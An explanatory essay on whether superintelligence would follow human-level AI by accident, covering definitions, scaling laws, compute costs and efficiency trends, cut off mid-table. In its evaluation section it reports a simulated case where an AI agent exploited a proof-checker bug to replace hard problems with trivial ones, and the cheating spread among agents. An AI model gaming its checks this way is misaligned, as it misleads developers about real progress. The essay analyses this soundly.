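# Whether AGI could exist without superintelligence, and what coordination could keep it so

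## What AGI, superintelligence and "by accident" mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system about as capable as a typical person at most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Many of the largest AI organisations aim to build AGI within the next decade, and many also say they aim to go beyond it. People disagree about whether superintelligence would follow human-level AI unless someone prevented it, or only if someone set out to build it.

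The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks superintelligence follows AGI more or less by default. In a TED talk that the Future of Life Institute quotes, he imagines machines that reach the level of a chimpanzee after many years of hard work, then the level of a village idiot after many more, and pass the physicist Ed Witten a few moments later. Others argue that a superintelligent system would take so much more computing power, data and money than a human-level one that nobody would build it by accident, so the world could choose to stop at human level.

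A good deal hangs on who is right. If Bostrom is, a world that wants AGI without ASI has to hold back a process that would otherwise run on by itself. If superintelligence needs its own budget and its own decision, the world has to restrain only the few actors who could pay for it. (Restraining them may still be very hard, given that some of them want to build it.)

### How high the bar is

Part of the disagreement comes from how people define the terms. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) uses "AGI" for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. An ASI must, at a minimum, reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work for ten years on a single problem, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. Taken literally, that is at least 100,000 person-years of expert work within a year, and the system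 must manage something like it on virtually every task people care about. The definition limits the experts to the technology of 2010. Some cutoff is needed, even if that date looks arbitrary, because people become more capable as their tools improve, and people with unlimited tools could match any ASI by building one first.

The same researchers considered a higher bar, at which adding a large group of humans to the system would no longer improve its results, but set it aside. They also grant that a system meeting a much lower bar, matching human experts across a broad range of tasks, would arguably be a form of superintelligence too. After all, no single person is an expert in law, medicine and chip design at once. Such a system falls between their AGI and their ASI, and they do not name it.

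*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to halt work towards ASI. It describes AGI as human-level performance across all cognitive domains, which is stricter than DeepMind's "most". Outside the draft treaty text, it describes ASI as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The treaty text instead defines ASI by the danger it poses, as any AI with cognitive abilities so far above ours that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A system might meet the treaty's definition with a few extraordinary skills and some mediocre ones, and whether it does depends partly on how well humanity can defend itself.

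Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) has the definition that most people in the field learned first: an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The comparison is with people, and the book does not require the system to outdo a whole research field. Bostrom also divides superintelligence into three forms, which *Superintelligence 5*, a guide to the chapter for a reading group, summarises:

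- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that work together, and it does best on problems that split into parts.
- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot.

Some of these forms are much closer to AGI than others, and speed is the closest. According to Bostrom's figures, which the guide cites, the components of digital hardware run about ten million times faster than neurons and communicate about two million times faster. No AI system turns those ratios directly into faster thought, but a median human mind running even a thousand times faster than a person would be formidable, and getting there from AGI might mostly require better chips or more of them.

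A collective superintelligence also looks close, because anyone who has one AGI can copy it, but how close depends on the comparison. EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, a short encyclopaedia entry, requires a system that vastly outperforms any current cognitive system overall, and current systems presumably include companies, universities and states. One participant in the reading group found this odd, since the threshold then depends on the kind of entity being discussed. Another replied that humanity today is clearly superintelligent compared with any one person. Both have a point. A large retailer arguably qualifies already if the comparison is with a single person, which makes the term much less interesting. Comparing with the best existing organisations raises the threshold to roughly where DeepMind put it.

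Quality is the hardest of the three to measure. Ten times the speed is clear, but according to the guide, it is not obvious what ten times the quality would be. Bostrom thinks each form could eventually produce the other two. If he is right, the distance to the nearest form matters most, because a fast or large workforce of ordinary digital minds could start designing a better mind.

Whether AGI could exist without superintelligence depends on how superintelligence is defined. If it means expert-level performance across the board, or a typical mind running at high speed, it is close to AGI, and it is hard to see how the world could have one for long without the other. DeepMind's higher bar leaves a wide gap between them in which development might slow, stall or stop. But that bar also makes stopping short of superintelligence look easier than it is, partly because of the definition itself.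 A system could fall well short of outdoing an entire research field and still be too powerful for anyone to control safely.

### Why no system is exactly human-level

The phrase "human-level AI" suggests a machine that resembles a person in what it can and cannot do. Nobody has built such a machine, and there is little reason to expect that anybody will. In *Superintelligent*, Yudkowsky grades a machine's performance within a single domain as subhuman, par-human, weakly superhuman, strongly superhuman or optimal. Even a "par-human" machine is better than most people in some parts of the domain and worse in others, and its performance is far more uneven across many domains.

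Today's systems are very capable at some tasks and weak at others. Genewein and colleagues mention AI runs that generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch and moved a codebase of 500,000 lines from one programming language to another in under two weeks. They also report that current models are limited in their ability to learn continually, handle very long contexts and plan robustly, all of which an ordinary office worker does without much thought. Great strength in a single field is not enough for superintelligence either. AlphaGo, for example, plays Go better than any human but can do nothing else.

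A system therefore becomes an AGI when its weaker skills reach the human median. By then its stronger skills will be far above the median, and Genewein and colleagues write that the first AGI will already be superhuman on many tasks. Human level is in this sense a minimum, so a government that permitted AGI but prohibited anything above human level would be permitting a machine that exceeded that level in many respects from the start.

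This brings superintelligence somewhat closer, because an AGI would already have made much of the progress from median to superhuman ability across its skills. But the skills that lag probably do so for a reason, and the last few could take longer than all the others.

There is also no natural boundary at the human level where progress would stop. DeepMind's researchers ground their definitions in the Legg-Hutter score, a theoretical measure of intelligence named after the two researchers who proposed it. The score is the average reward a system would collect across every task that a computer could in principle pose, with simpler tasks weighted more heavily. It is provably incomputable, but it is useful as a concept because it places all systems on one continuous scale, on which the median human is a point like any other. The scale doesn't show how hard it is to improve beyond that point,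 which is what the two sides disagree about.

### The argument for an intelligence explosion

The belief that superintelligence follows by default is older than any of these definitions. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

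Good's argument starts with a machine that surpasses the cleverest person alive, which is well above AGI. An AGI matches a typical person, and a typical person cannot design an AI system. AI would therefore have to advance from the level of AGI to that of Good's machine before the explosion could start. An AGI that was outstanding at programming and mathematics but typical at most other things might make that advance quickly, but this depends on a particular mix of skills that Good's argument doesn't cover.

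In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers restated the argument and made the missing step a separate premise. His premises are that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human; that if there is such AI, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human; and that if there is AI of that second kind, there will soon be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. "Soon" can mean years or decades. Each premise is qualified by "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to design further intelligent systems.

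That rider deserves more attention than it usually gets. In a reply to Chalmers, Prinz (2013) judged superintelligence likely but not quite inevitable, and gave natural disasters and a lack of motivation as examples of what might stop it. A lack of motivation just means that nobody wants superintelligence enough to do the work. If that counts as a defeater, someone who believes that ASI will arrive only where somebody sets out to build it can accept all three premises, and the argument does not settle the disagreement between that person and Bostrom.

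Other critics doubt that an intelligence explosion would happen at all. It requires the rate of improvement to keep rising as the systems get better. Genewein and colleagues, citing the philosopher David Thorstad, call this a strong assumption if it has to hold for long.

### Counting the computing

People who think that building superintelligence would require a separate decision usually argue from the amount of computing it would take, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer. Training compute is the total number of operations used to create a model, and inference compute is the number used to run it afterwards.

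Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, however long they take. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs at most 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format often used for AI. At that speed, one chip would need about 128 years to do as much arithmetic as went into R1, while 10,000 chips running at half that speed would need a little over nine days.

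Inference has no fixed total, since it goes on for as long as people use the model. Owners can spend more on it by letting the model reason for longer about each question, running it faster, or running more copies. Genewein and colleagues point out that running more copies does not make any one of them more intelligent, but that the copies could form large organisations of digital workers that are collectively much more capable.

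Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence draw on training and inference to different degrees. Higher quality comes mostly from training, although longer reasoning blurs the line, while speed and numbers come largely from inference. The claim that superintelligence would take vastly more computing than AGI is therefore at least two claims, one about training and one about inference, and one could be true while the other is false. A rule that counted only training FLOP would not cover inference, which is a large part of the computing at issue.

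### Three kinds of accident

A superintelligence arises by accident if nobody decided to build one. A race that every participant regrets is not an accident in this sense, because each of them knows what they are building. Three different events still count as accidents, and the argument from cost works better against some than others.

The most familiar is overshoot, where a company trains what it expects to be a somewhat better model, or an AGI, and gets one far more capable than it intended. Scher and colleagues take the possibility seriously because nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before training it. A company that hands its research over to AI systems could overshoot in a similar way, with even less idea of what the research will produce. The cost of computing is an argument against the simple version of this worry. No company would carelessly spend a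 thousand times its budget, so the argument is strong if superintelligence takes a thousand times the computing of AGI, but weak if it takes only twice as much.

Developers might also improve a system in many small, deliberate steps and recognise only later that one of them had made it superintelligent. This is more likely than it sounds because the definitions are hard to test. Nobody is going to assemble ten thousand experts for a decade as a control group, and nobody can safely test whether a machine is able to destroy humanity. Cost helps much less here, since a developer that knows exactly what it has spent may still have a poor idea of how capable the resulting system is. This uncertainty is why MIRI's draft prohibits activities that materially advance towards ASI as well as ASI itself. The draft also presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is aiming at superintelligence,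 so that inspectors need not prove intent.

Finally, superintelligence might emerge from many systems with no single project behind it. Genewein and colleagues describe two ways in which a collective of AGIs could become an ASI. In one, somebody orchestrates it. A firm that links a million copies into one organisation, for example, is surely making a deliberate choice. In the other, the collective organises itself under market and evolutionary pressures. Banks, laboratories and software companies might each run AGI agents for ordinary commercial reasons, and the agents might trade, specialise and share what they learn until together they could do what no human institution can. The computing involved could be as large as the argument from cost requires, but it would be spread over thousands of buyers, none of whom had chosen to pay for a superintelligence. Nobody can say with much confidence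 how likely this is, because emergence in systems of many interacting agents is poorly understood.

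## Why superintelligence might need far more resources than human-level AI

The argument from cost runs as follows:

1. A superintelligence needs many times the resources (computing, data, money and energy) that an AGI needs.
2. Anyone who spends on that scale does so deliberately, and other people can see it.
3. No cheap route to superintelligence avoids the spending.

Therefore superintelligence will not arise by accident.

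The writer Ramez Naam defended the first premise, arguing that a mind of intelligence 2 is probably more than twice as hard to create as a mind of intelligence 1, and that the difficulty might rise with the square or cube of the intelligence, or exponentially. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes him at length in order to rebut him. An article in Persuasion defends something close to the second premise, comparing the industrial process behind advanced AI to the one behind nuclear weapons and calling both extensive and largely traceable. *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* ("foom" is slang for a sudden leap to superintelligence) defends the third, arguing that any smarter mind, whatever its design, needs both more computing and more knowledge to learn from.

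None of these writers states the whole argument. Naam was arguing against the idea of a sudden runaway, and the Persuasion article was defending an international ban on superintelligence. The argument is pieced together from claims they made for those other purposes, and the claims do not fit together perfectly.

The argument also depends on how many times more resources superintelligence would need. According to *Complexity no Bar to AI*, I. J. Good speculated that if people could build a human-level machine, twice the cost would buy one above human level. A multiple that small would not prevent an overshoot, so supporters of the argument need a reason to expect a far bigger one. The best quantitative reason comes from scaling laws.

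### The price of a smaller error

Developers train a language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. The model's average error at this task is its "loss". A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates the loss to the resources used in training.

DeepMind researchers published the best-known scaling law in 2022 and it bears the name of their model, Chinchilla. As *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) recounts, they trained more than 400 models, which had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and learned from 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. With the constants that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives, the formula is

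L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is a floor. Text is partly unpredictable, so even an infinitely large model with infinite data would still make that much error. The other two terms are the reducible error, one part due to the model being too small and the other due to its having read too little.

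Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to trade model size against data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the best balance by substituting the budget into the error formula and differentiating. At that balance, the model and data terms of the reducible error always keep the same proportion to each other, so halving the reducible error requires halving both. Halving the model term takes 2^(1/0.34), or about 7.7, times as many parameters, and halving the data term takes 2^(1/0.28), or about 11.9, times as many tokens. Together, these increases require about 91 times as much compute. The reducible error is therefore proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.154.

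The figure of 91 is less certain than it looks because it depends on the exponents. If both were 0.34, it would be 59, and if both were 0.28, it would be 141. The fit is also based on models that are small by current standards. Training a model at the top of both the parameter and data ranges would have taken about 5 × 10²² FLOP, and GPT-4 took roughly 400 times that.

The formula predicts a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Only 0.25 of that loss is reducible. Halving the reducible part would take about 540 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens. This would require 91 times the compute and lower the total loss by 6%, to 1.81.

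*The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, gives a much larger figure. It uses the scaling laws OpenAI published in 2020, in which loss falls as compute to the power of −0.05. Halving the loss then means doubling compute twenty times, a factor of about a million. Ord remarks that a problem whose resource needs grow as the twentieth power of the quality wanted would rarely count as tractable. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) collects exponents measured in several later papers, and a typical one is 0.048, so his figure doesn't rest on a single study. But it is for halving the total loss, whereas the factor of 91 is for halving only the reducible part, the loss above a floor of 1.69. Ord's example goes from a loss of 6 to a loss of 3. Given that floor, a model at 1.94 could never halve its total loss.

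### Why the sum does not measure the distance to ASI

Nobody knows what loss an AGI or an ASI would have, or whether loss is even the right measure, so we can't conclude that ASI would need 91 times the resources of AGI, or a million times.

Ord estimates that training GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 took about 4 × 10²¹, 3 × 10²³ and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so each model took roughly 70 times the compute of the one before. By the Chinchilla formula, a 70-fold increase in compute cuts the reducible error to 52% of its previous value. Each new GPT therefore roughly halved the reducible error, and users noticed large differences between the models. The distance from AGI to ASI might be one such halving, which would take 91 times the compute, or three, which would take about 760,000 times, and the formula doesn't tell us which.

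The loss is an average over all text, most of which is routine. Learning to find the one clever step in a proof would barely lower a model's average loss, because so few tokens depend on such steps. The formula also covers only the first phase of training. Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year the later phases, in which models train on artificial tasks and highly selected data, have begun to use as much compute as the first phase, or more. Developers also depart from the Chinchilla recipe on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the recipe is optimal only for minimising the loss at a fixed training budget, and a company that expects many customers will train a smaller model for longer because it is cheaper to run.

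Small gains in performance can have very large consequences, even when returns diminish. According to a forum *Summary* of David Thorstad's paper against the singularity hypothesis, Thompson and colleagues (2022) found that exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains in performance. *Complexity no Bar to AI* uses chess to show how much such gains can matter. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was about 2882, and the best chess program of 2016 was rated 3358. Under the rating formula, the program has an expected score of 94% in a single game, and it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Similarly, a human has about 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat, and although the extra neurons surely brought diminishing returns, they were enough for humans to take over the planet.

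The same essay also rebuts Naam's argument that if the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design only a successor 70% as intelligent as itself. The essay replies that an AI can always copy itself and get 100%, and that Naam's series of successors converges only if every generation has the same fixed resources. If each doubling of intelligence takes more computing power than the last, a system that can get more computers can keep going. This is a good reply to Naam, but it doesn't challenge the premise that ASI needs far more resources than AGI. The essay accepts that premise, at least for the sake of argument, and adds that somebody will pay for them.

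### Whether human text leads only to human ability

Another reason to expect a large gap between AGI and ASI is that today's models learn mostly from things people wrote. *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* argues that a language model learns to imitate whatever produced its training text. A bigger model imitates more accurately, but even a perfect imitation of an average person is only as capable as that person. Nobody with an IQ of 1000 has ever written anything, so no amount of training on the internet will produce an imitation of such a mind.

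The post grants that a model could extrapolate somewhat beyond its sources. There is a little text by people with IQs up to about 160, and a model that used it well might reach 180, perhaps 200 or 220. The post assumes 240 to be generous. To go further, the developer would need a new internet written by agents at the 240 level. If each agent needs 2.4 times the computing of an ordinary one, and the new model needs 2.4 times as much text, producing that text takes nearly six times (2.4 × 2.4) as much computing as simulating the writing of the first internet would. The developer got the first internet free because people wrote it. The same multiplication applies at every later stage.

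IQ can't support this argument, because it only ranks people against a population. Someone with an IQ of 240 would not be 2.4 times as intelligent as the average person, and even according to the post, such high scores may mean little. Writing the training data may also take less compute than it sounds. A model with N parameters uses about 2N operations to produce a token and about 6N to learn from one, so writing a complete new training set in a single draft would take only a third as much compute as training on it. But if every token worth keeping required a hundred tokens of reasoning and discarded drafts, the writing would take about 33 times as much compute as the training. That would be a serious obstacle, but nobody knows whether the right number is three, a hundred or ten thousand.

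The imitation argument also has a gap, because predicting a text can be harder than writing it. A scientist who writes up an experiment reports what happened, but predicting the results from the description of the method requires understanding the experiment. Predicting human text very accurately might therefore require abilities that no human has.

In a postscript, the post exempts mathematics and perhaps coding, because computers can check answers quickly in those fields, which lets models generate their own training material and keep what is correct. It suggests that superhuman AI mathematicians may come long before equally good AI scientists. The exemption matters more now because practice on checkable tasks has become a large part of training. *The Problem* rejects the idea of a human-level ceiling altogether and predicts that systems with human-level generality will lead quickly to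 ASI.

Even if the imitation argument is right, it does not imply that AI progress would stop at AGI. The post predicts that agents will be superhuman in some ways and, overall, noticeably smarter than the smartest person who has ever lived, and that anyone will be able to run a great many of them. By some definitions, that is already superintelligence. One reader replied that the speed of progress beyond that point hardly matters, because people would lose control the first time an AI outsmarted the relevant humans.

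### Other things that could run short

Computing is only one of the inputs. Genewein and colleagues list seven bottlenecks that might slow or stop the move from AGI to ASI, and give a counter-argument for each. They consider the strength of each bottleneck an open question. Four of the bottlenecks affect the resources required: data, money and energy, new concepts, and evaluation.

**Data.** Under the Chinchilla formula, each halving of the reducible error takes twelve times as much text. The 17 trillion tokens in the example above are already more than five times the size of the filtered three-trillion-token collections that Genewein and colleagues mention, and another halving would take about 200 trillion. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade. Ten times the data would cut the formula's data term almost in half, about as much as a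 new GPT generation did, though developers could make this gain only once. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* is therefore too pessimistic in arguing that, if developers have used 10% of all books and internet text, the other 90% would bring only a small improvement.

The counter-argument is that AI can make its own data. Models trained naively on their own output stop improving or get worse, but they may do better if they use extra computing to improve their first answers and then learn from the results. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, reached superhuman play in chess and Go this way, starting with only the rules. Simulations can also supply data, wherever someone can build a good enough simulator. These methods make up for a shortage of data by using more computing. They weaken the claim that development will stall but, if anything, strengthen the claim that further progress will take a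 lot of resources.

Spending on AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year for a decade. Ten more years at that rate would multiply it by nearly 10,000, so a company now spending $1 billion a year would be spending almost $10 trillion. Growth will have to slow before then. Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* argues that forecasts of 100-gigawatt computing clusters ignore the supply chain. Making more of any advanced product requires making more of all its components, which takes plans, permits and people, all of them slow to put in place. Also, as models grow, chips spend more of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, so a cluster with twice the chips does less than twice the useful work.

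However, AI earns money that can pay for the next round of development. Ord points out in his Forethought piece that AI able to replace more than half of human labour would justify almost any cost, and that a company could keep reinvesting its profits until power, chips or data ran short. Genewein and colleagues think money may be only a marginal problem if progress comes mostly from better methods rather than greater scale. Physical limits are also not specific to superintelligence. An essay excerpted in OODA Loop's *Why AGI Will Not Happen* uses them to argue that AGI may never arrive either, which doesn't help anyone who wants to build AGI and stop there.

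**New concepts.** Alexander Lerchner, one of the DeepMind researchers, has proposed an "abstraction barrier". Current models learned concepts such as force and causality from people rather than discovering them. It seems highly improbable that a model trained on as many tokens as today's, but only on scientific knowledge from before Newton, would reason its way to general relativity. If this barrier prevents current models from forming new basic concepts, they may be superhuman only in speed and memory. A system that could form such concepts would have to test them against the physical world, and the pace of chemical reactions and living organisms would limit how fast it could do so.

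This would mean that superintelligence also needs laboratories and years of experiments. But the test with a pre-Newtonian model is a thought experiment that nobody has run. Human scientists also needed generations and many experiments to get from Newton to Einstein, so a model's failure to do it from old books alone would not show much difference between models and humans. Genewein and colleagues add that the barrier might keep each system near AGI without holding back a large group of them. They also suggest that training systems to learn by acting on the world might remove the barrier.

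**Evaluation.** Developers need to measure a system's abilities to improve them, and nobody has a practical test of general intelligence above the human level. People cannot mark superhuman work quickly enough, or in some cases at all. Automatic marking is quicker, but a capable system will find its flaws. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference at which AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott, but they could not stop the cheating. If this had been a training run, the developer would have rewarded the cheating and recorded it as progress.

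Developers could have AI write the tests, set AI systems to compete against one another, or judge them by open-ended goals such as scientific discovery. Success at open-ended goals is hard to fake, but the feedback is slow and patchy. The evaluation problem is a reason to think that ASI will not happen by accident, because it makes an unattended process of improvement less likely to keep going in the right direction for long. But it also makes the developer less likely to notice if the process did.

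These bottlenecks are a good reason to doubt that ASI would follow AGI within days, but a weaker reason to think it would cost any particular multiple of what AGI costs. Nobody has estimated what any of them would cost, and several turn into a need for more computing. The question is then whether anyone could spend the necessary money by accident.

### What the spending reveals

Rough arithmetic shows why the premise that the spending would be visible is attractive. Nobody knows how much computing an AGI would take, but if GPT-4 stands in for one and the next level needs 91 times as much computing, the total is 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Doing that in 100 days would take about 420,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at half their peak speed. If each chip costs $30,000 and draws 1.4 kilowatts with its share of the cooling and networking, the chips alone cost nearly $13 billion and the site draws about 600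 megawatts, as much as a mid-sized power station produces. A company would need its board, its bankers, a chip supplier and an electricity company to agree, and a building that size is hard to overlook, although a government that wanted to hide one would have some options.

But such sites are becoming normal. Genewein and colleagues, writing in late 2026, refer to gigawatt-scale investment in AI infrastructure. On the same assumptions, a one-gigawatt site holds about 700,000 chips, worth about $21 billion, and would finish the 91-fold run in two months. They also say the largest training runs are growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 91-fold increase takes a little over three years and a million-fold increase takes ten, if funding lasts. Companies could reach these levels by continuing what they do now, without making a special decision to do so.

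Companies now buy chips to sell AI services, such as answering customers' questions, writing their software and running their agents, and they train larger models because larger models sell. Ord notes that if financial returns rise faster than costs, one would expect a few companies each to invest as much as they can. A company aiming at superintelligence could use the same buildings, chips and power contracts as one that had never thought about it. This would remain true even under a ban. Keep The Future Human, which favours limits on computing to prevent superintelligence, expects that smaller, permitted models would still need huge amounts of specialised hardware.

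Nuclear weapons are a poor comparison here. Highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses, so a country that makes a lot of it is expected to explain why. AI chips have thousands, and their owner can switch between them very quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that a developer could run about twenty times as many AI researchers within hours by giving them priority over other work. The visible spending on chips would have happened years earlier, for a different and legitimate purpose.

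Nobody builds a gigawatt data centre by accident, but a company that builds one could still create superintelligence unintentionally. It could build the data centre to run a coding assistant, use it to train a better assistant, and end up with a system that was no longer a coding assistant. Cost rules out someone creating superintelligence by accident in a garage, but it does much less to rule out such an accident at a company that already owns the computers, which is where one would expect it to happen.

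### Whether a cheap route exists

Some people do not rule out superintelligence being built with few resources. *Foom & Doom 1* describes, and with some reservations defends, a scenario it calls a "brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team using very little computing builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months. A reader of the Persuasion article similarly objected that intelligence depends on having the right learning algorithm, and that superintelligence would need no more infrastructure than today's language models, and possibly less.

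The human brain is the best evidence for a route that needs few resources. A comment on *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen* estimates that training a human mind of the very highest ability takes no more than 3 megawatt-hours. A 20-watt brain uses about that much in seventeen years, and it costs a few hundred dollars at household prices. The 420,000 chips in the example above would use as much in under twenty seconds. The comparison somewhat favors the brain because it leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that produced the brain's design. Still, the brain runs on 20 watts, so no law of physics requires a power station for intelligence at that level.

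The brain proves that human-level intelligence can run on few resources, but it proves nothing directly about superintelligence, of which there are no examples. Even if ASI always takes a thousand times as many resources as AGI, it could still be affordable. If an AGI cost $1,000 to train, an ASI would cost $1 million, which is within reach of many companies and some individuals. The cost argument therefore needs superintelligence to be expensive in absolute terms, not just many times more expensive than AGI.

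*LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* most directly defends the claim that no route to superintelligence avoids a large increase in resources. It argues that, even with a better design, a mind k times as smart needs k times the processing power, plus a body of knowledge worked out by minds of its own level, and that the total resources needed grow roughly as k squared or k cubed. Those exponents are guesses, as the post more or less admits, and they are fairly mild. If "ten times as smart" is a meaningful measure, such a mind would need between 100 and 1,000 times the resources. The industry has managed increases that large before, as GPT-4 took about 5,000 times the compute of GPT-2.

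A route to superintelligence that needs fewer resources would more likely be used in an existing data centre than in a basement. Ord suggests in the Forethought piece that the inefficiency of current methods is a reason to expect better ones, and that somebody may one day find a design with much stronger returns and run it in the industry's data centres. A company that did this would not have to buy more chips, because it would already own hundreds of thousands, paid for by customers of its other services. Its accounts would therefore show no unusual spending when it moved from AGI to ASI.

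## How fast the resources needed fell

A large computing requirement prevents accidents only while it stays large. Suppose training a superintelligence takes a thousand times as much computing as training an AGI. That multiple applies to the methods developers know at the time, and their methods keep improving. A company could do more each year with the chips it already has, until a project that once required a board decision and a power station fit within an ordinary research budget. How long the requirement prevents accidents therefore depends on how fast it falls.

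### How researchers measure efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how little computing a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. If a new technique lets a developer match last year's model with a third of the FLOP, efficiency has tripled. Effective compute is physical computing multiplied by the gain in efficiency, so 10²⁵ FLOP with the new technique achieve as much as 3 × 10²⁵ with the old one.

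*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) counted the operations later programs needed to match the accuracy that the image classifier AlexNet reached in 2012. By 2019 that number had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Hardware improved about 11-fold over the same period, so better methods contributed more than better chips.

Language models are harder to track because they soon score near the maximum on any fixed test, and companies often keep their training compute secret. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes two approaches. One is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and fit a trend line to them. The other is to fit a statistical model in which capability depends on compute and date, and attribute any improvement that compute does not explain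 to better methods. Both approaches count better training data as better methods, and data may account for much of the gain.

### From three times a year to sixty

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold efficiency gain each year. The estimate comes from a statistical model fitted to more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023. Its 90% interval runs from 2 to 22 months, or from a 64-fold to a 1.5-fold gain each year. The estimate is now mostly of historical interest, since it stops in 2023 and covers only the first phase of training. It also assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any moment, which is false. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate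 might be as much as nine times slower. An Epoch AI writer who worked on the original estimate calls this problem potentially devastating.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 tests, because each is useful for only a short time. It assumes that a model's score depends on the difference between the model's capability and the test's difficulty, and uses 1,324 scores to place 179 models and all the tests on one scale. It then estimates how much capability extra compute adds by comparing models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, since models in a generation share a training recipe but differ in compute. Comparing that with progress across the industry gives a central estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

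The range around that estimate runs from no gain to 50-fold. Each Llama generation supplied only four models, and the result depends heavily on which generation is used. Llama 2 implies a fourfold gain a year, while Llama 3.1 implies a twentyfold one. Tracking the models with the most efficient methods, rather than the most capable models, gives a gain of about ninefold.

The highest of the well-known estimates comes from Aaron Scher of MIRI, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Using data from 2023 to 2025, he drew lines through the record-setting models at a series of capability levels. A weighted average of the slopes implied that the resources needed fell nearly 60-fold a year, while the median implied 16-fold. Individual slopes ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold, and some lines had only two points. After considering other evidence, Scher estimated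 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

One critic thought the result depended on two unusually inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Scher removed both and still got estimates of 44-fold and 16-fold, and the critic withdrew that claim. The critic still argued that the spread showed that the method was unreliable, and that newer models might do better partly because developers had trained them with the tests in mind. The two disagreed more about how much Scher's method had shown than about the speed of the fall. When they forecast how far the resources needed for one capability level would fall over the following year, Scher's central figure was 20-fold and the critic's was about 13-fold.

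A comparison of two Chinese models makes the higher figures easier to believe. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, trained with about a tenth as much compute, outperformed Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which had appeared seven and a half months earlier. One well-chosen pair does not establish a trend, however, and broader estimates vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times a year, while Epoch AI's piece gives a guess of ten times, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

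DeepMind's figure for growth in effective compute is also about tenfold a year, but it includes growth in spending. Genewein and colleagues multiply a 1.5-fold annual gain in hardware per dollar by 2.5-fold growth in spending and a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency, then round the product, 11.25, down to 10. The figure therefore doesn't show how much progress would continue on a fixed budget.

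Running costs are falling too, which matters if superintelligence takes the form of a fast mind or a large workforce. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. If that continued, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

### How long a thousandfold gap would last

If the compute needed for a task falls by a factor of r each year, a G-fold gap in compute closes in log G / log r years. The table applies this formula to three possible gaps between AGI and ASI. The 91-fold gap is the increase in compute needed to halve a model's reducible error under the Chinchilla formula, and the million-fold gap is Ord's figure for halving the total error.

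| Annual fall in compute needed | 91-fold gap | 1,000-fold gap | 1,000,000-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.1 years | 6.3 years | 12.6 years |
| 6-fold | 2.5 years | 3.9 years | 7.7 years |
| 16-fold | 1.6 years | 2.5 years | 5.0 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 1.7 years | 3.4 years |

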